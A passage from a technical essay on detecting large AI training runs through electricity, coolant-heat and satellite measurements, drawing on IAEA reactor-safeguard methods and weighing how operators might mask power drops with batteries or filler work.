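where P is the run's normal power and κ is the share that it still draws during the save. Ma, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling*, cite a measurement on 2,336 older A100 GPUs, in which power fell from about 0.45 megawatts to below 0.3. That puts κ at two thirds or less.

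In the Llama 3.1 405B run, each GPU saved between 1 megabyte and 4 gigabytes per checkpoint. If all 16,384 GPUs had saved 4 gigabytes, the total would have been 66 terabytes. Meta's storage system could take in 2 terabytes a second continuously and 7 at its peak, so GPUs that waited for the write to finish would have paused for 9 to 33 seconds.

Saving checkpoints in the background shortens the pause, because each GPU stops only to copy its data to the server's ordinary memory. The server then sends the copy to storage while the GPU trains. Salpekar and colleagues found that moving a gigabyte from ordinary memory to the GPU takes about 60 milliseconds. At the same speed in the other direction, a GPU could copy 4 gigabytes in about a quarter of a second. A power dip that short looks much like the normal pause at the end of an iteration, and the same equipment smooths both.

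Checkpoints can also be infrequent. Salpekar and colleagues save one every 100 iterations, or about every 33 minutes. *FFTrainer* (2025), a paper on faster recovery, warns that frequent saving significantly slows training even when it happens in the background.

An operator whose GPUs do pause for checkpoints can prepare for the dip in power, because the save times are known in advance. Ma and colleagues simulated a 50-megawatt data center with its own power supply, where checkpoints cut the load by about 1 to 3 megawatts for 90 to 150 seconds. Their scheduler started extra inference jobs up to five seconds before each pause and ended some of them early when training resumed. This cut the energy the site's battery had to absorb by 90 to 100 percent.

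Covering a failure in this way is much harder because it comes without warning and the drop in power is deeper. Ma and colleagues' scheduler could use 16,304 inference GPUs and was already short of capacity when the drop reached 3 megawatts. Their test used a small language model that added little power per GPU, so heavier filler work could cover a larger drop.

### Larger runs and faster recovery

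Since 2024, operators have made interruptions shorter and, for a given number of machines, rarer. The Llama 3.1 405B run had 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Meta's later 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 and spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on effective training. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports up to 97 percent for a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, keeping spare machines ready and updating the code without rebuilding the whole job each made recovery up to 11 times faster.

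Larger runs fail more often, which works against these gains. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU job, there would be one about every 50 minutes, and they don't explain the difference. With a failure every 18 minutes and a 10-minute restart after each, a run would train effectively only 44 percent of the time.

They therefore split the run into twelve groups of 8,192 GPUs, spread over four buildings. Each group holds a full copy of the model and exchanges gradients with the others at the end of every iteration. If a chip fails, only its group has to restart.

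In a test on 98,000 H100s, Salpekar and colleagues deliberately stopped one of the twelve groups of GPUs. The whole run stalled for about three minutes, then continued with the other eleven. It lost about another 100 seconds when the stopped group returned. They traced half of the first stall to two problems they believe they have fixed, and they expect that stall to fall to about a minute and a half. Their headline figure of three minutes for both stalls combined seems to include this expected improvement, but they had not yet retested at full scale with the fixes.

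Based on the 8.4-kilowatt figure, the servers in this run would draw about 103 megawatts. If stalled GPUs and their servers fell to a quarter of that, a meter covering all four buildings would record a drop of 77 megawatts for a few minutes. The load would then return to about 6 megawatts below normal until the missing group came back. However, the stall had triggered a power smoother, which was one of the two problems and delayed the run by 45 seconds. The smoother presumably softened the drop, but power readings would be needed to tell by how much.

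The normal rhythm of this run is also much slower than the 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second that Kimpson and colleagues used for training, because each iteration takes about 20 seconds. Shorter cycles within each iteration might still fall in that range.

Restarting the whole run after each failure becomes impractical at larger scales. *SPARe* (2026) projects a failure every five minutes on 600,000 H100s. If each restart took an hour, which the paper assumes as a harsh case, the run would make almost no progress. Developers already limit how much they restart. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes between recovering a single process, a small group of processes and the whole job, each of which takes longer than the last. The largest runs may therefore produce more frequent power drops than the Llama run did, but shorter and shallower ones.

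### How many stops would outlast a battery

An inspector can estimate how often a run will stop from its size:

stops per week = 168 · N / M

N is the number of GPUs, 168 is the number of hours in a week, and M is the average number of GPU-hours between interruptions. Published values of M differ widely. *TrainMover* (2024), for example, cites a Meta figure of one failure every 7.9 hours for a job with only 1,024 GPUs. For a run with 32,768 GPUs, the different rates give:

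| Basis for the rate | GPU-hours per interruption | Stops per week |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 83,000 | 66 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, unexpected interruptions | 51,000 | 109 |
| Meta's expectation for 100,000 GPUs | 30,000 | 184 |
| Meta's 1,024-GPU jobs | 8,100 | 680 |

*FFTrainer* reports that most GPUs average 80,000 to 100,000 hours between failures. At that rate, GPU failures alone would cause 55 to 69 stops a week. The first row is the most cautious choice and comes from a job of almost exactly this size.

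The inspector also needs to know how long the stops last. Salpekar and colleagues lost 3 to 5 percent of GPU time to recovery on the 32,000-GPU job. Spread over nine or ten stops a day, that is 5 to 8 minutes each, including repeated work. Nobody has published how the lengths vary, so I assume they average 6 minutes and follow an exponential distribution, in which longer stops are rarer. The share that last longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/6).

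The run's 4,096 servers would draw about 34 megawatts, and a stop would cut that by about 26. Dividing a battery's free capacity by 26 megawatts gives the longest stop it can cover:

| Free battery capacity | Longest stop covered | Stops per week that outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MWh | 1.2 minutes | 54 |
| 2.5 MWh | 5.8 minutes | 25 |
| 10 MWh | 23 minutes | 1 or 2 |
| 25 MWh | 58 minutes | almost none |

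A battery sized only to meet grid rules would therefore leave most of the stops visible. One with 10 megawatt-hours of free capacity would hide nearly all of them, if it could absorb 26 megawatts at once. At 66 stops a week, about one in six would begin within half an hour of the one before, perhaps before the battery had discharged the energy it had stored.

Very long stops are probably more common than this distribution implies. Salpekar and colleagues took between several hours and several days to trace numerical faults to particular machines, though the run may not have been stopped the whole time. Even so, a battery the size of the one at Colossus 1 could hide a 26-megawatt drop from the electricity meter for up to 23 hours, but the chips would still give off less heat.

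Filler work that ran separately from the training software could do the same job without a large battery. Filling 66 six-minute stops at 26 megawatts would take about 170 megawatt-hours a week. That would cost $17,000 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and add only about 3 percent to the run's energy use.

### Telling a restart from other interruptions

Scher and Thiergart listed synchronized changes across many GPUs as a possible sign of training, and cited Meta's swings of tens of megawatts. They judged that an operator could probably disguise the changes with a small loss of performance, for example by adding servers to a job slowly. Adding servers slowly would disguise a planned start, but it would not help when a chip fails and all the others stop with it. Still, the low cost of filler supports their conclusion for an operator who has prepared. Synchronized changes are more useful as evidence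 against an operator who smooths power only to satisfy the utility.

Even then, an inspector has to rule out innocent causes, the most dramatic of which are grid faults. Mughees and colleagues describe a July 2024 fault in Northern Virginia, after which data centers switched about 1,500 megawatts of load to backup supplies. A similar fault in July 2026 removed more than 3,000 megawatts. Inference sites are as likely as training sites to drop off the grid this way.

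Several features should help to separate the cases:

| Cause | Part of the site affected | Timing | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure in a large training run | Every GPU in the run | Random, day and night | Several minutes near idle, then the previous level |
| Failure at an inference site | Usually one small group of GPUs | Random | Hardly visible at the site's meter |
| Grid fault | Often the whole site and its neighbors | Matches the utility's records | When the site reconnects |
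| Curtailment for the grid | Part or all of the site | Follows a request from the utility | When the request ends |
| Software update at an inference site | Probably one group after another | Chosen by the operator, perhaps at quiet hours | Gradual |

The share of the site affected by a failure is probably the most useful sign. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference needs only dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, so a single failure at an inference site might lower the load by a few hundred kilowatts, compared with 26 megawatts in the example above. A hidden training run on a small part of a site would be harder to notice, because its failures could not lower the load by more than the run was using.

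The depth of the drop can help to identify a grid fault. When a site switches fully to backup power, the reading at its grid connection falls almost to zero. A stalled run causes a smaller drop because the idle hardware, the cooling and the rest of the building still draw power from the grid.

Curtailments may also look different at the two kinds of site. *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices* (2026) models a training site that can shut machines down only in certain time slots, when it has a checkpoint to return to. If real operators follow the same rule, a training site might respond to the utility's requests late, with the delay depending on when it last saved a checkpoint.

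One unexplained drop in power could have many causes, but dozens a week, of similar depth and at random times, would be hard to explain without a large job that stops as a unit. A long batch of scientific computing could also produce this pattern. If the run covers several buildings, their power draw should drop together even when the utility has no record of a fault.

Nobody appears to have tested any of this. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, a run may speed up or slow down but never stops. Ma and colleagues simulated how checkpoints disturb a power supply but did not examine whether an observer could recognize them. A proper test would need months of metered power from both training and inference sites, with a log of what caused each interruption. Meta has published interruption counts but not the corresponding power data. The power data that Vercellino and colleagues have published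 comes from short jobs on at most 64 GPUs and does not cover failures.

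## Measuring heat in the cooling system: a method from nuclear inspection

A large battery can keep a data center's electricity reading level while a training run stalls, but the chips still cool down. An inspector could detect this with a method used by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. At some reactors, IAEA instruments track the flow and temperature of the cooling water, which together give the reactor's power.

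### How the IAEA uses heat

In a uranium-fueled reactor, some of the neutrons turn uranium-238 into plutonium-239, which can be used in bombs. Running the reactor at higher power produces more neutrons and so potentially more plutonium. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon, 2016) warns that a country could run a research reactor above its rated power, or for more hours than it declares, and falsify the operating history. If inspectors have a power record they can trust, they can put an upper limit on how much plutonium the reactor could have produced.

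The IAEA is mainly concerned with reactors that produce more than about 25 megawatts of heat. *Safeguards at research reactors*, a 1996 article by Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm in the IAEA's bulletin, cites studies showing that a smaller research reactor cannot make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year, the amount at which the IAEA can no longer rule out the possibility of a bomb. Making 8 kilograms a year at 25 megawatts means producing just under 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day. At the time, about 10 of the roughly 180 research reactors and similar facilities under IAEA inspection exceeded the 25-megawatt threshold.

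The IAEA's 2011 handbook *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* describes the advanced thermohydraulic power monitor. Its temperature probes and ultrasonic flow sensors take readings in the primary cooling loop, which carries heat away from the reactor core. A computer calculates the reactor's power from these readings and adds it up over time to give the total energy. Inspectors use the result to judge whether the reactor ran as declared and whether it could have made a substantial amount of bomb material. The readings do not depend on radiation levels, which change when an operator rearranges the core.

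The IAEA uses its own sensors, separate from the operator's. The computer sits in a cabinet designed to show signs of tampering, with a backup power supply for short outages. The system encrypts any data it sends to the IAEA's offices. Before installation, technicians run each system on simulated signals for at least 90 days, about as long as it must work between inspectors' visits. The IAEA's 2019 article *Verifying the Research* adds that remote readings can reduce the number of visits.

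Few reactors have such a monitor. According to *Neutrino Detectors as Tools for Nuclear Security* (2019), the IAEA monitors power in real time at only a few research reactors, typically those above 25 megawatts. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) explains that inspectors do not use these monitors at ordinary light-water power plants because the devices are intrusive, costly and hard to maintain. Reid and colleagues write that the method has had "some success" but could become more capable and practical with more investment.

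Research reactors have also been a weak point in nuclear inspection generally. *Nu Tools* (2021) notes documented cases of misuse that IAEA inspections missed. Many of the cases Reid and colleagues describe involved laboratory-scale experiments, probably too small to measurably change a reactor's total heat.

### The heat balance in a data center

In a liquid-cooled building, most of the chips' heat leaves in water or a similar coolant. The power follows from the same formula that Fishman (2024) gives for the 5-megawatt research reactor at McMaster University in Canada:

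Q = ṁ · c · ΔT

Q is the heat removed each second, in watts, and ṁ is the coolant flow in kilograms per second. The specific heat c is the energy needed to warm a kilogram of coolant by one degree, about 4,190 joules for water. ΔT is the coolant's temperature rise between inlet and outlet. Removing 1 megawatt with a 10-degree rise takes about 24 kilograms of water a second, so a 100-megawatt site needs about 2.4 tonnes a second at the same temperature rise.

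If the errors in flow and temperature are independent, the relative error in Q is

δQ/Q = √[(δṁ/ṁ)² + (δΔT/ΔT)²]

Small errors in temperature matter because the inspector subtracts two similar readings. The international standard for platinum thermometers, IEC 60751, allows the common Class A grade an error of 0.15 degrees plus 0.002 times the temperature in Celsius. With coolant entering at 30 °C and leaving at 40 °C, the allowed error is 0.21 degrees for the inlet thermometer and 0.23 for the outlet thermometer. The combined error is about 0.31 degrees, or 3.1 percent of the temperature rise. Calibrating the two thermometers against each other would reduce it considerably. The table assumes a flow meter accurate to 1 percent and, for calibrated pairs, an error of 0.05 degrees in each thermometer.

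| Thermometers | Temperature rise | Error in heat | Unexplained energy at 100 MW over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, uncalibrated | 10 degrees | 3.3% | 7.1 GWh |
| Class A, uncalibrated | 5 degrees | 6.2% | 13.3 GWh |
| Calibrated pair | 10 degrees | 1.2% | 2.6 GWh |
| Calibrated pair | 5 degrees | 1.7% | 3.7 GWh |

The last column assumes the error is constant over the whole period, so watching for longer does not reduce it. For comparison, 10²⁶ operations take 9.6 gigawatt-hours at the B200's measured 8-bit efficiency and about 2 gigawatt-hours at Rubin's listed 4-bit efficiency. Even in the best row, the error is large enough to hide the Rubin run.

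Large sites usually have many cooling loops, which helps because independent measurement errors partly cancel in the total. If 40 equal loops each had an independent error of 3.3 percent, the error in their total would be only about 0.5 percent. A fault shared by every sensor, such as a bad calibration by the manufacturer, would not cancel.

Power plants can measure heat more precisely. *Search for neutrino oscillations on a long base-line* reports a physics experiment at the French nuclear plant at Chooz that relied on a heat measurement with a claimed precision of 0.6 percent. The plant's engineers measured water flow, pressure and temperature in the loop where water boils. Boiling a kilogram of water takes well over a million joules, while warming it by 10 degrees takes about 42,000, so an error of a few tenths of a degree matters far less when the water boils. A data center would need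 very good thermometers to reach 0.6 percent.

Flow meters also drift. Chemical deposits foul the type most power plants use, which makes the plant's calculated power wrong, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. Operators guard against such faults by measuring the same thing in different ways. The NBSR, a US research reactor, has two types of thermometer and more than one flow sensor, as *Managing Systematic Errors in the NBSR Thermal Power Determination* (2017) describes. An inspector could do the same, which would also make tampering easier to notice.

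The sensors can be fitted without cutting into pipes. Kanda, Sharp and colleagues measured the total coolant flow at a Canadian power reactor with an ultrasonic meter clamped to the outside of the pipe. Baker and colleagues list analog sensors for AI data centers among the equipment that someone still has to design or identify, but much of the equipment for measuring heat already exists.

The operator still controls the pipes. A hidden bypass that carried a tenth of the coolant around the flow meter would lower the heat reading by a tenth. The operator could also declare a mixture of water and glycol but fill the loop with plain water, which carries several percent more heat per degree. To detect these tricks, an inspector would need to trace the pipes and sample the coolant. The operator could also run the pumps faster. Doubling the flow would halve the temperature rise and so double the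 thermometers' relative error, but it would also raise the pumps' power use roughly eightfold, which an inspector could notice.

### Checking batteries and hidden supplies

The inspector can compare the heat with the electricity reading. For equipment inside the same boundary,

Q = P_metered + P_unmetered − dS/dt − dH/dt

where S is the energy in batteries and H is the heat stored in the coolant and the building. When a battery charges, dS/dt is positive and less heat comes out than the electricity meter would suggest.

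In the 32,768-GPU run, the servers draw 34 megawatts, and their draw falls by 26 megawatts when a chip fails. If a battery absorbs those 26 megawatts, the electricity meter shows no change. The servers still give off 26 megawatts less heat, although the battery adds back a megawatt or two while charging. Over a six-minute stop, the servers give off 2.6 megawatt-hours less heat than they would have during training.

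Measuring heat in the cooling system helps most when every rack has its own battery, as with EasyRider, because a heat meter can sit on the coolant pipe outside the racks.

The same balance can reveal a supply that the inspector has not metered. Over 90 days the storage terms become negligible, so any lasting excess of heat over metered electricity must come from another source. If computing equipment receives 100 megawatts through the meter and 20 from a hidden generator, the coolant carries away 120 megawatts. The 20-megawatt excess is about five times the error in the table's first row. A hidden supply of 2 megawatts would be smaller than that error, though a calibrated pair might be just accurate enough to detect it.

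The electricity and heat measurements must cover the same equipment. A site's electricity reading includes chillers and pumps, while the loop through the racks carries mainly heat from the computing equipment. The rack-loop reading can therefore also help estimate how much of the site's power goes to computing. At a 100-megawatt site, a PUE of 1.2 to 1.3 puts the computing equipment's share within a range about 6 megawatts wide. A rack-loop reading with an error of 1.2 percent would narrow this to about a megawatt either way, which would tighten the limit on how much computing the site could have done.

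### How coolant blurs fast changes

Heat takes time to reach the sensor. The simplest model treats the coolant as a single well-mixed tank of mass M, which the chips warm and the flow cools. The heat leaving the tank then follows

τ · dQ/dt = P − Q, with τ = M / ṁ

where P is the power of the chips and τ is the time constant, the time in which Q closes 63 percent of the gap after a sudden change. With 5,000 kilograms of water per megawatt and a flow of 24 kilograms a second, τ is about 210 seconds. EasyRider's battery follows an equation of the same form with a time constant of 10 seconds, so this much water blurs the load about 20 times as heavily.

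A regular cycle with period T keeps a fraction 1/√[1 + (2πτ/T)²] of its size. A single stop that lasts for a time t reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−t/τ) of its full depth. The results depend heavily on how much water lies between the chips and the sensor:

| Change in the chips' power | Share left with 5,000 kg per MW | Share left with 500 kg per MW |
|---|---|---|
| One-second cycle | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 20-second cycle | 1.5% | 15% |
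| One-minute stop | 25% | 94% |
| Six-minute stop | 82% | nearly 100% |
| Ten-minute stop | 94% | nearly 100% |
| Daily swing | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

In the middle column, a one-second swing of half a megawatt either side of the average changes the coolant temperature by about 0.004 degrees each way. The thermometer would probably take several seconds to respond, so heat measurements cannot replace a fast electricity meter for detecting the iteration cadence. The 26-megawatt stop would still show as a dip of 21 megawatts after six minutes. Calibration errors matter much less for measuring this dip than for measuring total energy, because a thermometer that always reads 0.2 degrees too high still measures the fall correctly.

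A short stop leaves a shallow dip that lasts longer than the stop itself, but the total amount of missing heat stays the same. The inspector can partly undo the blurring by rearranging the equation:

P = Q + τ · dQ/dt

This works reasonably well for changes over minutes, but over seconds it magnifies the noise. If the measured temperature rise has a random error of 0.01 degrees, taking the difference between two readings one second apart produces an error of about 0.3 megawatts for each megawatt of load.

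These calculations are idealized. Water in a long pipe stays mostly unmixed, so the signal is delayed but not flattened as much. Heat exchangers between loops and metal plates on the chips add further delays. The pumps may also change speed to hold the outlet temperature steady, so the inspector has to record flow as well as temperature. The safest approach would be to measure the delay on site by having the operator switch a known load off and on while the inspector watches the sensors.

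Kimpson and colleagues mention thermal emissions as another channel for checking computing but leave them to later work. A test on liquid-cooled racks, with an actual training run and deliberate failures, would show how far the simple model can be trusted.

### Where the heat can go astray

Some data centers keep a tank of chilled water so that they can run their chillers when electricity is cheaper or keep cooling the chips if the chillers fail. Such a tank can smooth heat output the way a battery smooths power draw. With a temperature difference of 10 degrees, each cubic meter stores about 11.6 kilowatt-hours. Hiding the six-minute, 26-megawatt stop from a sensor at the cooling towers would take about 220 cubic meters. Flattening a daily swing of 15 megawatts either side of the average would take about 9,900 cubic meters, roughly four Olympic swimming pools. If the inspector puts the sensors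 between the chips and the tank, they measure the heat before it reaches the tank, so the tank's size doesn't matter.

Heat carried away by air is harder to measure. Even racks with liquid-cooled chips may use fans to cool their memory, network equipment and power supplies. In many buildings that air passes over coils of chilled water, so a sensor on the main water loop still measures its heat. But if the building blows the warm air straight outdoors, a meter on the liquid won't measure that heat. Removing 1 megawatt with air that warms by 10 degrees takes about 83 cubic meters of air a second, some 3,500 times the volume of water needed to do the same. The air may leave through dozens of openings, at speeds and temperatures that vary across each one. An inspector might do better to measure the electricity going to the air-cooled equipment, or to test how that equipment's heat varies with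 the heat from the liquid-cooled chips.

A site that sells waste heat, for instance to warm nearby homes, sends some of its heat out through another pipe. A sensor on the rack loop would include that heat, but one at the cooling towers would miss it. The sale can also help the inspector, because the buyer probably has a heat meter for billing, which provides a record that the operator did not write.

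An operator with an unmetered power supply might also build an unmetered cooling loop. The IAEA checks each reactor plant's design at least once a year, and Reid and colleagues explain that the capacity of the pumps and heat exchangers can show whether a reactor could run above its rated power. An inspector could likewise compare a data center's installed cooling with its declared load, although sites need spare cooling capacity for hot days and breakdowns.

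The most serious problem is filler. If the operator keeps the chips busy with pointless arithmetic during a stop, neither power use nor heat output falls. An electric heater in the coolant loop, on the same side of the sensor as the racks, would also keep both readings steady, even if the servers had failed.

Heat measurements therefore make it harder to hide a stop with storage, but the operator can still hide one by turning the energy into heat. That requires enough spare heating capacity to replace 26 megawatts within seconds, which an inspector could look for. Heaters of that capacity would be hard to justify in a building that has to remove heat, but filler software would be much easier to explain because honest operators use it to protect the grid.

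### Water use at sites with evaporative cooling

Some sites remove heat by evaporating water in cooling towers. Evaporating a kilogram of water at about 30 °C takes 2.43 megajoules, so removing a megawatt-hour of heat by evaporation alone uses about 1.5 cubic meters of water. A site that removed 100 megawatts this way would evaporate around 3,600 cubic meters a day.

Cooling towers take in more water than they evaporate, because minerals build up in the water and the operator has to drain some of it. Draining one liter for every four evaporated raises the intake to 25 percent above the amount evaporated, and draining one for every two raises it to 50 percent above. A site also needs less water for the same computing on a cold day, because more of the heat leaves by warming the air. An estimate of total heat based on the water bill could therefore easily be wrong by tens of percent.

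The water record is more useful for detecting changes or checking past operation. A hidden generator powering 20 megawatts of extra load would raise evaporation by about 700 cubic meters a day, a fifth of the total in the example. If the site's declared load and the weather were similar to the year before, the operator would have to explain the difference. Utilities may also hold bills from before any inspector arrived, a period that a new heat meter cannot cover. But monthly bills cannot show interruptions that last minutes, and they may omit water from wells and recycled supplies. Sites with dry coolers also evaporate little or no water.

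### Where the comparison with reactors fails

A heat meter measures energy equally well in a reactor and a data center, but how much an inspector can conclude from the energy differs between the two.

In a reactor, heat comes from splitting atoms, and each split releases nearly the same amount. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* gives values from 201.7 million electronvolts for uranium-235 to 212.4 million for plutonium-241, a range of about 5 percent. The operator cannot change these values. The number of neutrons available to make plutonium also has a physical limit, so total heat limits fairly firmly how much plutonium the reactor can make. The actual amount depends on the reactor's design and what the operator puts in it.

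On the A100, by contrast, the energy for one declared operation varied by a factor of about 25 across the number formats and inputs that Kimpson and colleagues tested. The operator chooses both the format and the inputs, and measuring the energy as heat instead of electricity does not narrow that range.

The ceiling also falls as chips improve. The IAEA was using its 25-megawatt threshold in 1996, and in 2019 it still roughly separated reactors with real-time monitors from those without. A similar threshold for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would fall from 4.5 megawatts for B200 chips using 8-bit numbers to 0.9 megawatts for Rubin chips using 4-bit numbers. If an agreement set a limit in megawatts, the limit would have to be revised for each new generation of hardware.

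Reactor inspectors can also check what the energy was for by counting fuel, sealing equipment and wiping surfaces for traces of material. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm explain that even when the operator is careful, separating plutonium leaves behind small amounts that laboratories can detect. A training run leaves no such residue in the cooling system, so if the heat meter fails for a week, the inspector cannot sample the pipes afterward to find out what the chips were doing.

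## Cooling equipment and heat seen by satellite

Using electricity meters and heat sensors requires cooperation from the operator or the utility. Without it, an inspector can still view the cooling equipment from above, because a large data center usually keeps much of it outdoors. Analysts use the fans to estimate how much heat the site could remove, and therefore how much power its computers could draw. Infrared cameras can add some evidence of whether the equipment is running.

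### Counting chillers at Colossus 2

xAI's second Memphis site, Colossus 2, makes a good test case because its owner has published figures to compare with the images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group turns such images into megawatts. Its analysts identify the type of cooling unit and count the units and their fans, which takes images with pixels of about 30 centimeters. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. Two formulas give the site's power:

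IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE compares maximum power levels, not energy use. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

The analysts counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

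At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted 121 air-cooled chillers in an image from September 8, 2025, enough for about 200 megawatts, or 1.65 megawatts each. SemiAnalysis had counted 119 on August 22 and reached about the same total. The site then grew quickly:

| Date | What the images show | Power the cooling could support | Epoch AI's figure for IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 121 air-cooled chillers | 200 MW | Not yet operating |
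| October 2025 | Battery looks complete, gas turbines look connected | About the same | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | One array of large dry coolers running, a second half built | Consistent with the figure at right | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Roof of a third building half complete | About 850 MW | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (forecast) | Three more cooler arrays | About 1,390 MW | 1,531 MW |

The figures in the last column come mainly from SpaceX's filing with US securities regulators, not from the fans. The filing gives the power of the site's first group of servers as 210 megawatts, which Epoch AI multiplies by 1.14 to allow for other IT equipment, for a total of 239 megawatts. The figures for April and June are calculated the same way. The cooling estimates were 84 percent of the disclosed value in October and 90 percent in June, so they support the company's account, but an inspector without the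 filing would have had only these lower estimates.

Epoch AI expects its model's estimate of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For June 2026, that means a range from about 610 to 1,190 megawatts. The model's estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of the other figures Epoch AI had for comparison. This comparison somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because Epoch AI adjusted the model after seeing larger errors against the same reference data.

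Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. Epoch AI at first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious outdoor fans, so the model does not cover it.

An error of a factor of 1.4 matters little if the inspector only wants to know whether a site could have carried out a large run. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2's peak speed at 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take about 13 hours, or between 9 and 18 hours if the estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 either way. But the same error makes the method useless for finding a hidden run that takes up a tenth of a busy site.

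Images can also reveal unmetered generators, which can make an energy total inaccurate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that photographs taken from an airplane in April 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first site, Colossus 1, when the company had permission for 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12. An inspector can count turbines this way even if the operator never mentions them, but can't count any that are inside a building.

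### Capacity against use

A site's fans and chillers show how much heat it could reject, but they look much the same in an image whether the chips inside are running at full load or waiting for a power connection. Even a full site may never use all its cooling, because some units are spares.

Claims about a site's size often exceed what its installed equipment can support. Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 was far below its claimed 1 gigawatt, because images showed only 350 megawatts of cooling. That argument is sound if analysts have found all the cooling, since a site cannot keep running more computers than it can cool. But 350 megawatts of cooling does not prove that the computers use 350 megawatts, or any power at all.

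Sometimes an ordinary photograph can show that equipment is running. Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain* cites colored fringes on many of the cooling fans, and cars parked at the entrances, as evidence that two buildings are operational. Many imaging satellites record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each color. The fringes show that the fans are turning, but fans can turn slowly, so the fringes are weak evidence of how much heat is leaving.

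Satellite images may not show changes inside a finished building. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all of that site's computing, an estimated 340 megawatts. An image from June 15 showed solar panels beside the building, but Epoch AI notes no major changes to the data center since February, even though one developer had taken over from another, possibly with quite different work. The Federation of American Scientists' report likewise concludes that ordinary satellite images are better for tracking construction than operations.

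### What an infrared camera measures

Every surface gives off infrared radiation, and warmer surfaces give off more. A thermal camera measures that radiation and converts it into a brightness temperature, the temperature at which a perfect emitter would radiate the same amount. A running chiller should therefore look warmer than one that is off.

The sharpest commercial images come from the British company SatVu. ESA's *About HotSat-1* gives the specifications of the company's first satellite, which worked from June to December 2023:

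| Property | HotSat-1 |
|---|---|
| Pixel size | 3.5 m looking straight down, 6.8 m at a 45-degree angle |
| Area of one image | 3.5 by 4.5 km |
| Time between views of one place | 1 to 2 days |
| Smallest temperature difference | 2 degrees or better |
| Wavelengths at night | 3.7 to 5 micrometers |
| Wavelengths by day | 4.5 to 5 micrometers |

A 3.5-meter pixel is wider than many chillers, so each reading mixes the chiller with the ground or roof beside it. As a result, it is easier to tell active rows of equipment from idle ones than to tell single units apart.

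During the day, sunlight reflects off surfaces in the same wavelengths the camera records, which is why the satellite used a narrower band then. Sunlight also heats roofs and paving well above the air temperature. Night images avoid both problems, although concrete stays warm for some hours after sunset. Clouds block these wavelengths at any hour, so an infrared satellite cannot provide the oversight "regardless of weather" that SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises.

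Estimating a chiller's heat output in megawatts from its surface temperature is much harder than detecting that it is warm. Air-cooled equipment sheds nearly all its heat into the air that its fans blow through it, and radiates only a tiny part. Suppose one of the 1.65-megawatt chillers at Colossus 2 has a top surface of 30 square meters at 40 °C, in surroundings at 30 °C. The surface emits about 63 watts per square meter of extra radiation, or 1.9 kilowatts in total, roughly a thousandth of the heat that the chiller removes. An inspector would have to infer the other 99.9 percent from the surface temperature, without knowing how fast the air was moving.

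The temperature of the exhaust air would be a better guide if the camera could measure it. Pulse 2.0's *Data Centers Can Raise Nearby Temperatures By Up To 4 Degrees* describes an Arizona State University study of data centers around Phoenix, which found that air leaves the condensers 8 to 14 °C (14 to 25 °F) warmer than its surroundings. An error of 2 °C in that difference is 14 to 25 percent, before counting any error in the airflow. Wind adds to the error because it cools the surfaces and blows the warm air sideways, so the same load can look cooler on a windy night.

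Surfaces also differ in emissivity (ε), the share of a perfect emitter's radiation that they actually give off. If the inspector assumes a slightly wrong value, the error in temperature is about

ΔT ≈ (λT² / c₂) · (Δε / ε)

where λ is the wavelength, T the temperature in kelvin and c₂ a physical constant, 14,388 micrometer-kelvins. For a surface at 30 °C and the middle of the night band, a 5 percent error in emissivity shifts the result by 1.4 degrees. Paint usually has a high emissivity, but bare metal has a low one and can look tens of degrees colder than it is. Comparing a surface with itself on different nights removes most of this error, so changes at one site are more trustworthy than differences between sites.

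Evaporative cooling can hide much of the heat, because the air leaving a cooling tower may be hardly warmer than the air entering it. Two sites that each reject 100 megawatts, one through dry coolers and one through cooling towers, could look quite different in infrared. Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an inspector would need to convert the infrared signal to heat separately for each part of the site.

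### Thermal images of real sites

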